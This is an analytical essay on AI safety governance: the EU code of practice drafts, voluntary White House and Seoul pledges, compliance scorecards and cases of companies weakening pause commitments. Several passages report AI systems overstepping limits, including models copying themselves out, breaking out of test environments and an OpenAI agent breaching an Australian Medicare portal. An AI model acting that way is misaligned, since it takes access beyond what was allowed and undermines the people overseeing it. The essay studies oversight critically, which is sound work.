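The treatment of illegal discrimination shows how the drafts changed. The second draft divided risks into systemic risks, which companies had to assess, and additional risks, which they could consider. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to be moved to the optional group, and the third draft moved it. Under that draft, a company had to look for this risk only if the company itself judged it reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

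The result matched the companies' request, which suggests that their arguments reached the chairs. The workshops may not have been the reason, since anyone could make the same case in writing. The chairs might also have found the argument sound, because the Act's extra duties concern dangers specific to the most capable models, and much simpler software can discriminate too.

The final text partly reverses the change. Companies must now follow a structured process to look for systemic risks of several broad types, including risks to fundamental rights. They must also assess four named risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination isn't one of the four, so a company must consider it but may conclude that it isn't a systemic risk of its model.

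The early drafts would have required companies to carry out "due diligence" on datasets they obtained from others, and would have prohibited uses of a model that infringe copyright. Corporate Europe Observatory found that the third draft reduced both to duties to make "reasonable efforts". This makes a breach much harder to prove. If a model reproduces a novel, that alone could break a prohibition, but under a duty to make reasonable efforts, the novelist would also have to show that the company didn't try hard enough.

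Whistleblower protection also became weaker. Soder and Prović write in *From Code to Compliance* (2025) that earlier drafts contained provisions on whistleblowers, while the final text only refers to the existing EU directive, which probably wouldn't protect staff in the United States. This slightly understates the final text, which also mentions informing workers of the company's whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against people who report risks to the authorities. But it lists these only as examples of a healthy risk culture, so a company could omit one of them and still argue that it had complied.

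Critics could document all of this because the drafts were public. Nobody can do the same for the other texts.

### Texts agreed in private

Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text went through public drafts or an open consultation. Companies had no need to lobby for changes because they could veto their own promises. They almost certainly had more influence over these texts than they had in Brussels, even though there were no complaints about watering down.

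As a result, the promises are worded generally, which makes them easier for companies with different practices to accept, and the companies keep the right to interpret them. The 2023 text was meant to last only until regulation covering much the same issues took effect.

The G7 code of conduct is an intermediate case. The G7 countries adopted it in October 2023 through the Hiroshima Process, and more than 50 other countries have endorsed it, according to Soder and Prović. It calls on developers of advanced AI to publish transparency reports, assess risks and put appropriate safeguards in place. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, added a scheme for developers to report how they apply the code. When Soder and Prović wrote in July 2025, many details were still unsettled.

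This gives the G7 code an outside body that collects answers, which the White House and Seoul texts lack. If companies answer the same questions every year, a reader can compare them and may notice that one has dropped a practice without announcing it. But the answers are the companies' own accounts, and participation is voluntary. A developer that doesn't want to explain itself can stop reporting, though doing so would be somewhat embarrassing.

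A more varied group contributed to the Dumfries House Principles than to the White House or Seoul texts, and the Principles require the least of all the texts. LaCasse writes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the negotiations lasted two months, and calls the companies signatories, but the Ditchley Foundation names them only as participants in its own announcement.

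Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists all ten principles, several of which would be difficult to break. One is that "prudence at the frontier is common sense". Another is that AI "is an essential engine of human progress", which isn't a promise. The practical notes beneath the principles are more specific. For example, people should be able to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the most consequential decisions about health, justice, education or security. A patient refused such an appeal could quote this note, but it doesn't specify whether the hospital, the developer or the government should have provided the appeal.

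Thesis9 suggests that campaigners and journalists can cite the principles against a company that later behaves differently. This is useful, but only against companies that care about the comparison. *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the drafters wanted only to offer values and limits against which companies and governments could judge their own choices. Including academics and charities in the drafting may have improved the values, but it gave nobody the power to enforce them.

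### What the EU code contains

The final code has three chapters with 40 measures in total. The transparency chapter applies to all developers of general-purpose models, with an exception for some open-source ones. Its three measures centre on a standard form where a company records how it built the model and what the model can do, for regulators and businesses that use the model. The copyright chapter has five measures. One requires web crawlers to obey machine-readable instructions that owners use to refuse the use of their work, such as a site's robots.txt file.

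The other 32 measures are in the safety and security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. Its drafters expected it to cover between 5 and 15 companies at a time. Soder and Prović contrast this with the roughly 33 models that already exceeded the Act's initial threshold of 10²⁵ basic computing operations in training. The gap may be smaller than it looks, since one company can have several such models.

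Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, set out ten commitments:

1. **Framework.** Adopt a safety and security framework, follow it and keep it up to date.
2. **Identification.** Work out which systemic risks the model poses, and develop scenarios of how each could lead to harm.
3. **Analysis.** Test the model, estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and keep watching after release.
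4. **Acceptance.** Decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and go ahead only if the model stays within that limit.
5. **Safety mitigations.** Add safeguards that can withstand people who try to get round them.
6. **Security mitigations.** Protect the model against theft and unauthorised access, unless a freely downloadable model is already more capable.
7. **Model reports.** Give the AI Office a report on each model, with the reasons for considering its risks acceptable.
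8. **Responsibility.** Assign responsibility for risk at every level of the company and provide the necessary staff, money and computing power.
9. **Incidents.** Track serious incidents and report them to the authorities.
10. **Documentation.** Keep records for the AI Office, and publish summaries where these are needed to deal with the risks.

Under the fourth commitment, which is the central one, a signatory defines its own risk tiers, decides which are acceptable and judges whether its model falls within them. The code regulates how the company makes these decisions. The tiers must be measurable, at least one must be higher than the model has reached, and the company must leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something. The code doesn't specify, for instance, how much help a model may give to someone trying to make a pathogen.

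The company then has to defend the decision to the AI Office. Its model report must contain a detailed justification, the conditions under which that justification would fail, and the results of all relevant tests. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. Random selection makes it harder for a company to show only its best results.

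MediaLaws says that adherence to the code brings a presumption of compliance with the Act, but Samwald and colleagues state that adherence isn't "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The AI Office could accept that a company had followed the code and still find that it had broken the law.

### The duty to have a safety framework

The White House text contains no such duty. Its closest equivalent is a promise to test models before release, partly with outside experts, so the table compares that promise with the later two texts.

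| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | GPAI Code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The seven companies | Every company that joined | Signatories with systemic-risk models |
| What they must do | Test models, with some outside help | Publish a framework on severe risks and follow it | Adopt a framework, follow it and review it |
| When | Before release | By the next summit, in France in February 2025 | At least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and no more than four weeks after notifying the Commission of it; review at least every 12 months |
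| To whom | No named recipient | The public, with sensitive details for "trusted actors" such as home governments | The AI Office, unredacted, within five business days of approval; a public summary where necessary |
| What would show a breach | A release with no outside testing | No document by the deadline, or one without thresholds | A late or missing framework, or company records that contradict it |

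The Seoul text gave outsiders almost no way to check whether a company followed its framework. A company could skip a test that its policy required, and outsiders would learn of it only if the company or an employee told them.

Under the EU code, the company must search for such lapses itself. Its review must cover "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence" since the last review and include a plan to prevent more. The company has to notify the AI Office of its framework and any updates, but the notification rule doesn't mention this review, so the AI Office would probably have to ask for it. A dishonest review would be risky for the company because the AI Office can request the underlying records and check the review against them.

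The EU code requires companies to publish less about their frameworks than the Seoul text does. The Seoul signatories promised to publish their frameworks, subject to limited exceptions. Signatories of the EU code must publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may also remove commercially sensitive information. A company that had signed only the EU code could therefore give the regulator a great deal of information while telling journalists little. The regulator has better means of checking than journalists do, but if it were slow or under political pressure, fewer outsiders would be able to notice.

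The standard for a good framework is also somewhat circular. The code requires a "state-of-the-art" framework and "appropriate" measures, which may rest on best practice. It defines best practice as the methods that developers of these models accept as best for assessing and reducing risk. The AI Office can therefore point to a company's rivals if that company falls behind them, but it loses this argument if they all become less careful. It can still rely on the general duty to keep risks acceptable.

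### Reporting incidents to the authorities

In 2023 the seven companies promised to "work toward" sharing information with one another and governments, including about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. The Seoul text repeats the phrase in a shorter form. Neither text defines an incident, sets a deadline or names an office to receive reports. A company that told no government about a serious accident could say it was still working towards sharing information, so a breach would be hard to prove. Both texts also encourage outsiders to report flaws, but those reports go to the company. The G7 code specifically mentions incident reports, but also only as something to work towards.

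The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", whether or not they sign the code. Those that sign also accept fixed deadlines for sending a first report to the AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities.

| What the model's involvement led to | Days to report after the company learns of that involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
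| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its copying itself out | 5 |
| A person's death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental-rights law | 15 |

The model's involvement can be indirect, and a reasonable suspicion of it is enough to start the reporting period. The first report must cover what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and what the company is doing about it. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report, including an analysis of the cause, is due within 60 days of the resolution.

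For example, a developer that learns on 1 June that criminals used its model in a serious cyberattack must report it by 6 June. If it reports that day and the matter is still open, it must send an update by 4 July. If it resolves the matter on 20 July, it has until 18 September to send the final report. An official could check each of these dates against a calendar.

It is harder to establish when the company found out. A developer that doesn't look for incidents may not learn of them, in which case the deadline never starts. To prevent this, the code requires signatories to review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and other businesses how to report problems. They must keep the relevant documents for at least five years. To prove that a report was late, the AI Office would look for an internal message or customer complaint from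 before the date the company gave.

What counts as "serious" is also open to argument. If a model breaks out of a test environment and does no damage, its developer might treat the event as a near miss. The code sets no separate deadline for near misses. A report includes them only as background, when the company has noticed a pattern connected to an incident that did cause harm, so regulators could miss some of the most useful warnings. To make companies less reluctant to report, the code states that doing so isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

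### How much of the code was new

The EU's drafters kept the basic steps of the Seoul text but replaced thresholds with "tiers". They also kept some of its clause on how outsiders take part "if at all". A framework under the code must describe "whether and, if so, by what process" outside input affects the decision to go ahead.

Soder and Prović list thresholds set in advance among the details that the code added to existing company policies. The voluntary Seoul commitments had called for such thresholds a year earlier, so the credit belongs to them, and partly to Anthropic and OpenAI, which had published frameworks before the Seoul summit. At the summit, 16 developers promised to do what only a few had been doing, which probably made it easier for the EU to treat the practice as normal.

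*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), by Stelling, Yang and colleagues and published by Oxford's AI governance institute, compares the code with company practice more systematically. The researchers searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, such as safety frameworks and reports on individual models, for passages relevant to each measure in the third draft's 16 safety and security commitments. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

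This is good evidence that most of the draft's measures had some precedent, which weakens the complaint that the drafters had invented unrealistic demands. It is much weaker evidence about industry practice as a whole. The sample included more than a dozen companies, so a measure could have five precedents and still be missing from most companies' documents. A relevant passage might also describe something less strict than the measure. Because the researchers compared documents, a company that described a test but never ran it would count as a precedent. The researchers stated that the mapping doesn't indicate whether any company complies with the law.

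The comparison's results don't carry over exactly to the final code, which has 10 safety commitments where the third draft had 16. Many of the company documents also date from a period when developers knew the Act was coming, and some developers may have written their policies with the EU's requirements in mind. If so, the practice that the code appears to have copied was partly a response to the Act.

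The code's clearest additions concern outside evaluators. The Seoul signatories affirmed a commitment to "internal and external red-teaming", meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, but the text doesn't specify when outsiders must test a model or how much access they get. The code normally requires independent evaluation before release, and a company that skips it must show that it qualifies for one of two exceptions. After release, the company must usually give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. Evaluators who depend on a company for access have a reason to soften their criticism. These rules reduce that pressure, though the company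 still chooses the selection criteria.

The final code has no key performance indicators, meaning agreed measures of whether companies achieve its aims, although Article 56 provides for them "as appropriate". MediaLaws reports that the Commission accepted this in its assessment of 1 August 2025 because the code was new and the companies differed in capacity, and that it encouraged participants to consider developing some later. Officials can therefore check whether a company has filed its reports on time, but they have no agreed measure of whether its models have become safer as a result.

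## Studies that score companies against their commitments

Neither the White House nor the Seoul text names anyone to measure compliance, so researchers and campaigners have made their own scorecards. They score each company by comparing what it has published with a list of criteria. The results depend heavily on which criteria they choose and how they treat a company that has published nothing.

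### Scoring the White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight promises of 2023. Seven companies made the promises first, eight more, including Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The researchers split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from a phrase in the White House text. They looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and news reports.

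The White House text includes a promise to empower "trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with abuse of a company's products, but doesn't explain what empowering them would involve. Wang and colleagues required a company to identify such a team and to show in its documents that the team had adequate resources, authority to deal with risks, or both. They searched the documents by hand and also used Perplexity, an AI search service, to find anything the company had done since the start of 2023 that might fit.

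Adobe scored 0 because its description of the AI ethics engineering team it had set up four years earlier didn't show that the team had any power. Amazon, which had described training its employees in fairness and privacy, also scored 0. Google and Inflection, a chatbot company, scored 1 because they made trust and safety assessments part of their pre-launch process and let their teams use a full range of tools against malicious users. No other company passed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The scores might have been different with a more lenient scorer who accepted that a team existed, or a stricter one who asked whether it could stop a launch.

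Two of the four researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgments, or 75.6 per cent. All four discussed the other 117. The researchers call 75.6 per cent substantial agreement, but two people marking yes or no at random would agree about half the time. The disagreements average about seven per company, so a gap of one or two indicators, such as that between OpenAI, which passed 25, and Anthropic, which passed 24, means little.

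The average score was about 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Average scores also varied widely between promises.

| Promise | Average score | Some of the results behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% | Half of the companies made no such models |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 reported capabilities; 5 reported safety evaluations |
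| Research on risks to society | 55% | 2 showed that they empowered trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | All 16 belonged to a forum; 2 shared non-public information with the government |
| Testing by deliberate attack | 35% | 8 showed that outsiders had taken part; 2 covered every risk listed |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | None showed that it helped citizens understand the technology |
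| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 8 scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | 11 scored zero |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. The 17 per cent figure comes from the paper's abstract, but the results section gives 22.9 per cent. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which has full marks in the grid of scores but is listed in the text among the eleven companies with zero. The text also says that no company got full marks, so 17 per cent is probably right. The version that Wang and colleagues published in conference proceedings has the same mismatch. Its abstract gives the overall average as 54 per cent, and its results section gives 53.3. Removing Palantir's three doubtful points would lower that average only to 52.7.

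### When a company has published nothing

A company scored 0 on an indicator whether it had published nothing about it or its documents showed that it fell short. Wang and colleagues defend this by saying that the promises were public and prominent, and that a company can raise its score by publishing more. But only one of the eight promises was about publishing, so a company could have kept the other seven without publishing evidence and still scored very badly.

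The problem is greatest for security. A company that guards its weights well but never discusses the subject would score zero, while one that describes excellent controls its staff routinely ignore would get full marks. Anthropic lost a point because its policy described access controls without specifically stating that they limited access to the weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that complete openness about security could weaken it. They also point out that at least one company satisfied each of the three security indicators, so others could presumably disclose a little more without helping thieves.

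The method can also produce scores that are too high. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with Thorn, a child-safety organisation, and with a national centre for missing and exploited children. Wang and colleagues note that the end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation, but they gave companies credit for helpful steps even when the companies' other actions undermined those steps.

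A score of zero is fairest for public reporting, because a company that publishes nothing has broken its promise to report. Every company described what its models could do, which helps to sell them, but only five published safety evaluations, which the White House text also called for. This is the study's best evidence of broken promises, although some of the other eleven might reply that the promise didn't cover their models, because the July 2023 text applied only to models more powerful than the best then available, and the September text only to models more powerful than the company's own best.

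### Promises that didn't apply

The 92 per cent score for marking AI-made content is much too high. Eight of the 16 companies made no models that generate audio or images, but Wang and colleagues gave them full marks anyway. Anthropic received four of its 24 points this way. Among the companies that did make such models, the average was about 84 per cent, still the best result for any promise. Without the cases where the promise did not apply, the companies passed 50 per cent of all the indicators instead of 53.

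On weight security, by contrast, some signatories scored zero even though they largely don't build models and so had few weights to protect. Such a company could gain four points from one irrelevant promise and lose three on another. Wang and colleagues blame the White House for asking the same things of very different companies, and recommend that future commitments specify which kinds of company each promise applies to.

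Companies and scorers sometimes interpret the promises differently. Salesforce counted its rewards for people who find security flaws as fulfilling the promise on outside reports, but it got no point because it hadn't said that the scheme covered its AI systems. Meta presented its publications about its models as information sharing, but Wang and colleagues counted only sharing that went beyond what the public could read. The text is loose enough to make either reading defensible. Anthropic has a web page that matches each of its commitments with what it has done. The researchers recommend this practice to other companies, but note that such a page doesn't prove that the actions were sufficient.

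### Why some signatories scored higher

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. They averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the other ten companies. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher, averaging 69 per cent, than the eight that signed that September, which averaged 45 per cent.

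These are nearly the same finding, because the forum's six members were all among the first seven signatories. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 per cent, below the average for the September group. So early signing doesn't seem to be associated with a high score unless the company is also in the forum, though one company isn't enough to establish this.

Joining the forum also earned companies points directly. Wang and colleagues accepted membership as evidence for two indicators, one on sharing information with other companies and one on belonging to a body that shares information about risks. Excluding those two indicators narrows the gap between members and other companies from about 34 percentage points to about 30. The forum's work may explain some of the remaining gap, since it publishes technical reports partly meant to help companies keep their commitments. The gap could also reflect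 the fact that members are among the largest and most advanced developers, with more staff to do safety work and write about it.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' business practices already fitted the promises better. This would be the selection effect described earlier, and the study can't separate it from any effect of signing because it has no scores from before July 2023 and no companies that didn't sign. The search also covered the six months before the first promises. Adobe earned a point for forming the Content Authenticity Initiative, a coalition for marking the origin of digital content, although it launched the coalition in 2019 and a promise made in 2023 can't have caused that.

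An earlier inquiry also relied on the companies' own accounts. A year after the first signing, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original companies what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found more progress on testing and watermarking than on sharing information or public reporting, which is similar to what they found in the companies' published material. To supply the missing information, they suggest that signatories of future commitments publish a report after six months, explaining what they did for each promise and whether they would have done it anyway. A company would have some incentive to exaggerate how much the commitments changed its behavior.

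### Counting the frameworks promised at Seoul

The simplest way to score the Seoul promise, which was due in February 2025, is to count the published frameworks. In March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, included 12. Ten came from the 16 original signatories, and the other two from Nvidia and Magic, a coding company. Six signatories had published none: Mistral, Inflection, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. METR listed IBM and Samsung separately because IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung's framework was for on-device AI.

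At most ten of the original 16 companies therefore met the deadline in full, and one of those ten, xAI, had published only a draft. This is better than the White House study found for most promises, but fairly poor given that a company could keep this promise by writing a document.

Progress afterwards seems to have been slow. Later in 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) still counted twelve companies with a framework. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies, reported that two of the original signatories still had work to do after more than two years. Zhipu, by then renamed Z.ai, had no published framework, and the index urged Mistral to publish a full one.

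### What the frameworks contain

Stelling and colleagues then scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. Most of the group worked at SaferAI, an organisation that had already rated companies' risk management. Lily Stelling had also led the comparison of company documents with the third draft of the EU code. The group gave a score, quotations, reasons and suggestions for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, so readers can see the basis for each score.

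The criteria come from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Under these criteria, a good framework first states the most risk the company will accept, as a probability and a severity. It then pairs each warning sign with a standard for safeguards. For example, a company might promise that once a model can guide a novice through half the steps of making a pathogen, its filters will stop 99.9 per cent of requests for such help.

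Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues calculated that an imaginary company that matched the highest-scoring company on each criterion would score 54 per cent.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from matching the best company on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
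| Treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance, perhaps because companies could borrow arrangements that banks and airlines already use, but few had done so. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. For risk analysis, even the best practices combined reach only 39 per cent, but low scores are more excusable there because some of the methods may not exist yet.

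The median score of 18 per cent measures how well companies' frameworks matched the researchers' list, not how many of their promises the companies kept. The Seoul text doesn't require a risk officer or most of the other things on the list, so a framework could satisfy it and still score badly. The standard is also partly the researchers' own, because it follows a proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the study. Someone who thinks nuclear power is a poor model for AI development will give the absolute scores little weight, but the comparison with what rival companies had already written is harder to dismiss.

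The study is more useful for judging whether outsiders could tell if a company broke its own framework. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. For major steps such as pausing development, most companies wrote that they "may consider" acting or would act "as appropriate", and it was often unclear who would make the final decision. A company with such a policy could carry on in almost any circumstances without contradicting it. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better for companies' own planning than for holding companies to account.

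Precise thresholds raise a company's score, but they also make it easier to show that the company crossed one, so a cautious lawyer might well prefer a vaguer document. A company could also raise its score substantially just by rewriting the document. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect practice, and that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was.

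They also found that some companies had made their frameworks weaker or less specific when revising them. Without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders struggled to tell a sensible update from a retreat.

### The July 2026 report of weakened pledges

In July 2026, the NPR-distributed radio programme Here & Now covered a study that found companies were backing away from their safety promises. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) identifies the study as the summer edition of the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index about twice a year.

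For this edition, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. It used public documents, research papers, news reports and safety test results, and sent each company a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. The experts' individual grades are confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed.

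| Company | Overall, summer 2026 | Overall, winter 2025 | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | D | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | D- | F |
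| Mistral | F | not graded | F | D- | F |

The companies scored lowest on existential safety, which covers how a company plans to keep control of AI systems much more capable than today's. The leading companies scored highest on sharing information, which is easier than solving a hard research problem.

Four companies had lower overall grades than in the winter, and only Meta had a higher one. The Future of Life Institute scored OpenAI at 2.28, and a C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI may have dropped a grade because of a few hundredths of a point. But xAI and DeepSeek each lost at least a third of a point. Longer-term comparisons are rougher because the first edition, in November 2024, covered six companies and the indicators have since changed.

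The finding that made the news was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to certain danger thresholds. In some cases, they had made the pause depend on what competitors did. Reviewers called these changes "moving goalposts".

This finding deserves more confidence than the grades because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new versions of a company's policy. It also agrees with what Stelling and colleagues found the year before. The overall grades barely reflect it. Anthropic kept its C+ and still had the best grade for safety frameworks, even though the institute's main recommendation to the company was to restore the commitment to pausing that it had weakened. When a grade averages dozens of items, a company can weaken its most important promise and make up for it with better scores on other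 items.

### Objections to the index

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers are prominent researchers who share its concerns. A less worried panel would probably have given higher grades, at least on existential safety. The index also covers matters outside the White House and Seoul promises. The reviewers criticised Anthropic for its military work, for example, so a low grade may reflect disapproval of something the company never promised to avoid.

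Five of the nine companies answered the questionnaire. The other four (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) also have the four lowest scores, probably partly because companies that take safety less seriously are less likely to reply, and partly because not replying lowers a company's score. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the higher response rate showed that the companies cared, and that the survey was already influencing their internal discussions. It is plausible that the companies that replied care, but nobody outside them can check whether the survey is influencing their discussions.

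Mistral objected that the index penalises open models. Its customers can download its models and build in the controls they need, so Mistral argues that a few companies shouldn't decide in private what is safe for everyone. This is a reasonable complaint about criteria that assume a developer controls how people use its model, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had no full safety framework, which it had promised at Seoul to publish. A developer of open models can describe how it tests them before release, when it can still hold them back.

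Of all the results in these scorecards, the index's test results come closest to measuring safety itself, but they show only how a model responded to a set of test questions. None of the studies counts thefts of model weights or attacks carried out with a model's help, so none can show whether the promises reduced such harm. A company could improve its grade every year while the danger from its models grew faster than its precautions.

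### Less disclosure, and the EU code

Companies' scores vary widely between the three studies, but their rankings vary less. Anthropic passed 80 per cent of the White House indicators, scored 34 per cent for its framework and got a C+ in the safety index, and it ranked first or second each time. The similarity in rankings is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three studies relied largely on what companies publish, and Anthropic publishes a lot.

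The Foundation Model Transparency Index avoids this difficulty because it measures only disclosure, so zero is the correct score for silence. According to Wang and colleagues, who modelled their method on it, the index scores developers every year on 100 indicators. These cover the data and computing power that go into a model, its capabilities and risks, and how people use it.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the whole field, says that frontier developers "are disclosing less" and that independent tests don't always confirm what developers report. If so, scorecards based on public documents are becoming less reliable. A repeat of the White House study would give lower scores to companies that disclosed less, even if their conduct hadn't changed, and would still rely on unverified claims from those that kept publishing.

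None of these studies scores companies against the GPAI Code, and their methods would suit it badly. The code requires signatories to publish summaries at most, so an outsider who counted a lack of public evidence as failure would give a low score to a company that had fully complied. Outsiders could still score the summaries.

The code and similar laws have probably already affected the documents that companies publish. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the EU and the United States approached. These frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-making authority.

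## Pledges kept, changed and broken, and who could punish a breach

Case studies can show what a company did when following its policy went against its interests, while a scorecard can show only that the policy exists. Six cases from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to follow from the promise to its consequences. They aren't a representative sample, because journalists write more about broken promises than kept ones, and breaches that companies keep secret can't be studied.

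### Two promises rewritten before their test

In its first safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023, Anthropic promised that if its models became too dangerous for it to contain, it would stop training more powerful ones until its safeguards were adequate. The promise applied regardless of what rivals did, except in extreme emergencies. A later revision gave Anthropic some room to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without adequate protections.

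In February 2026 Anthropic published a third version of the policy, which dropped the unilateral commitment. The new text separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave much the same reason to Time, which reported the change in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026).

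Dropping the pledge brought Anthropic criticism but no other consequences. The Future of Life Institute urged the company to restore the commitment. In November more than 1,000 people signed a statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Center cited the dropped pledge as one of its reasons.

Anthropic's argument has some merit. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that slows down while its rival is determined to race does worse than one that races. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and the promise was valuable mainly because competition would make it hard to keep. Reputation presumably gave Anthropic a reason to keep the promise, but no law or contract required it to, and competition seems to have outweighed reputation before the company ever had to pause.

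OpenAI also made its promises depend on what its rivals did. Under its *Preparedness Framework* of December 2023, it would deploy a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. In April 2025 it added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

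The reasoning is that once a dangerous system is available elsewhere, holding back a second one prevents less harm. The conditions also make the clause better than quietly weakening the pledge. But the clause makes OpenAI's promise depend partly on its least careful competitor. If each of five rivals independently had a 5 per cent chance in a given year of releasing a high-risk model without proper safeguards, the chance that at least one would do so is about 23 per cent. If the rivals have similar clauses, one company's lapse could allow all the others to relax their safeguards.

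Neither company clearly broke its Seoul commitments by making these changes. The text in AGORA allows signatories' approaches to "evolve" if they publish their reasons, and both companies published theirs. It is unclear whether a company may drop its promise not to deploy an intolerably risky model, and nobody has the job of deciding.

### Two late disclosures

Whether Google kept its pledge depends on what counts as a release. The 2023 White House commitments, which AGORA also reproduces, called for companies to publish reports on significant new models, including the safety evaluations they had done. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025. It published a model card, a short document on the model's abilities, limits and testing, 22 days later, on 16 April.

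Google said the model was still experimental, according to Zeff's TechCrunch article *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025). The company said it had tested the model and intended to publish a card once the model became generally available. The card came out three weeks after the public began using the model in March. That was late for those users but two months early by Google's standard, since the model did not become generally available until June.

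In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul pledge, according to Time's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025). No penalty followed. Google published the card after press criticism, and concern for its reputation may have led it to publish sooner, though it might have published then anyway. Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text set a deadline that could have settled the dispute.

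The delay in OpenAI's case was longer. In 2023 and again at Seoul, the company promised to "work toward" sharing information with governments. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

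Mascellino groups the incident OpenAI disclosed with others in which models reached beyond their test environments during testing. That explains the breach but not why the government heard about it only three months later. How serious the delay was depends partly on when OpenAI itself found out. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and his government began planning tighter rules.

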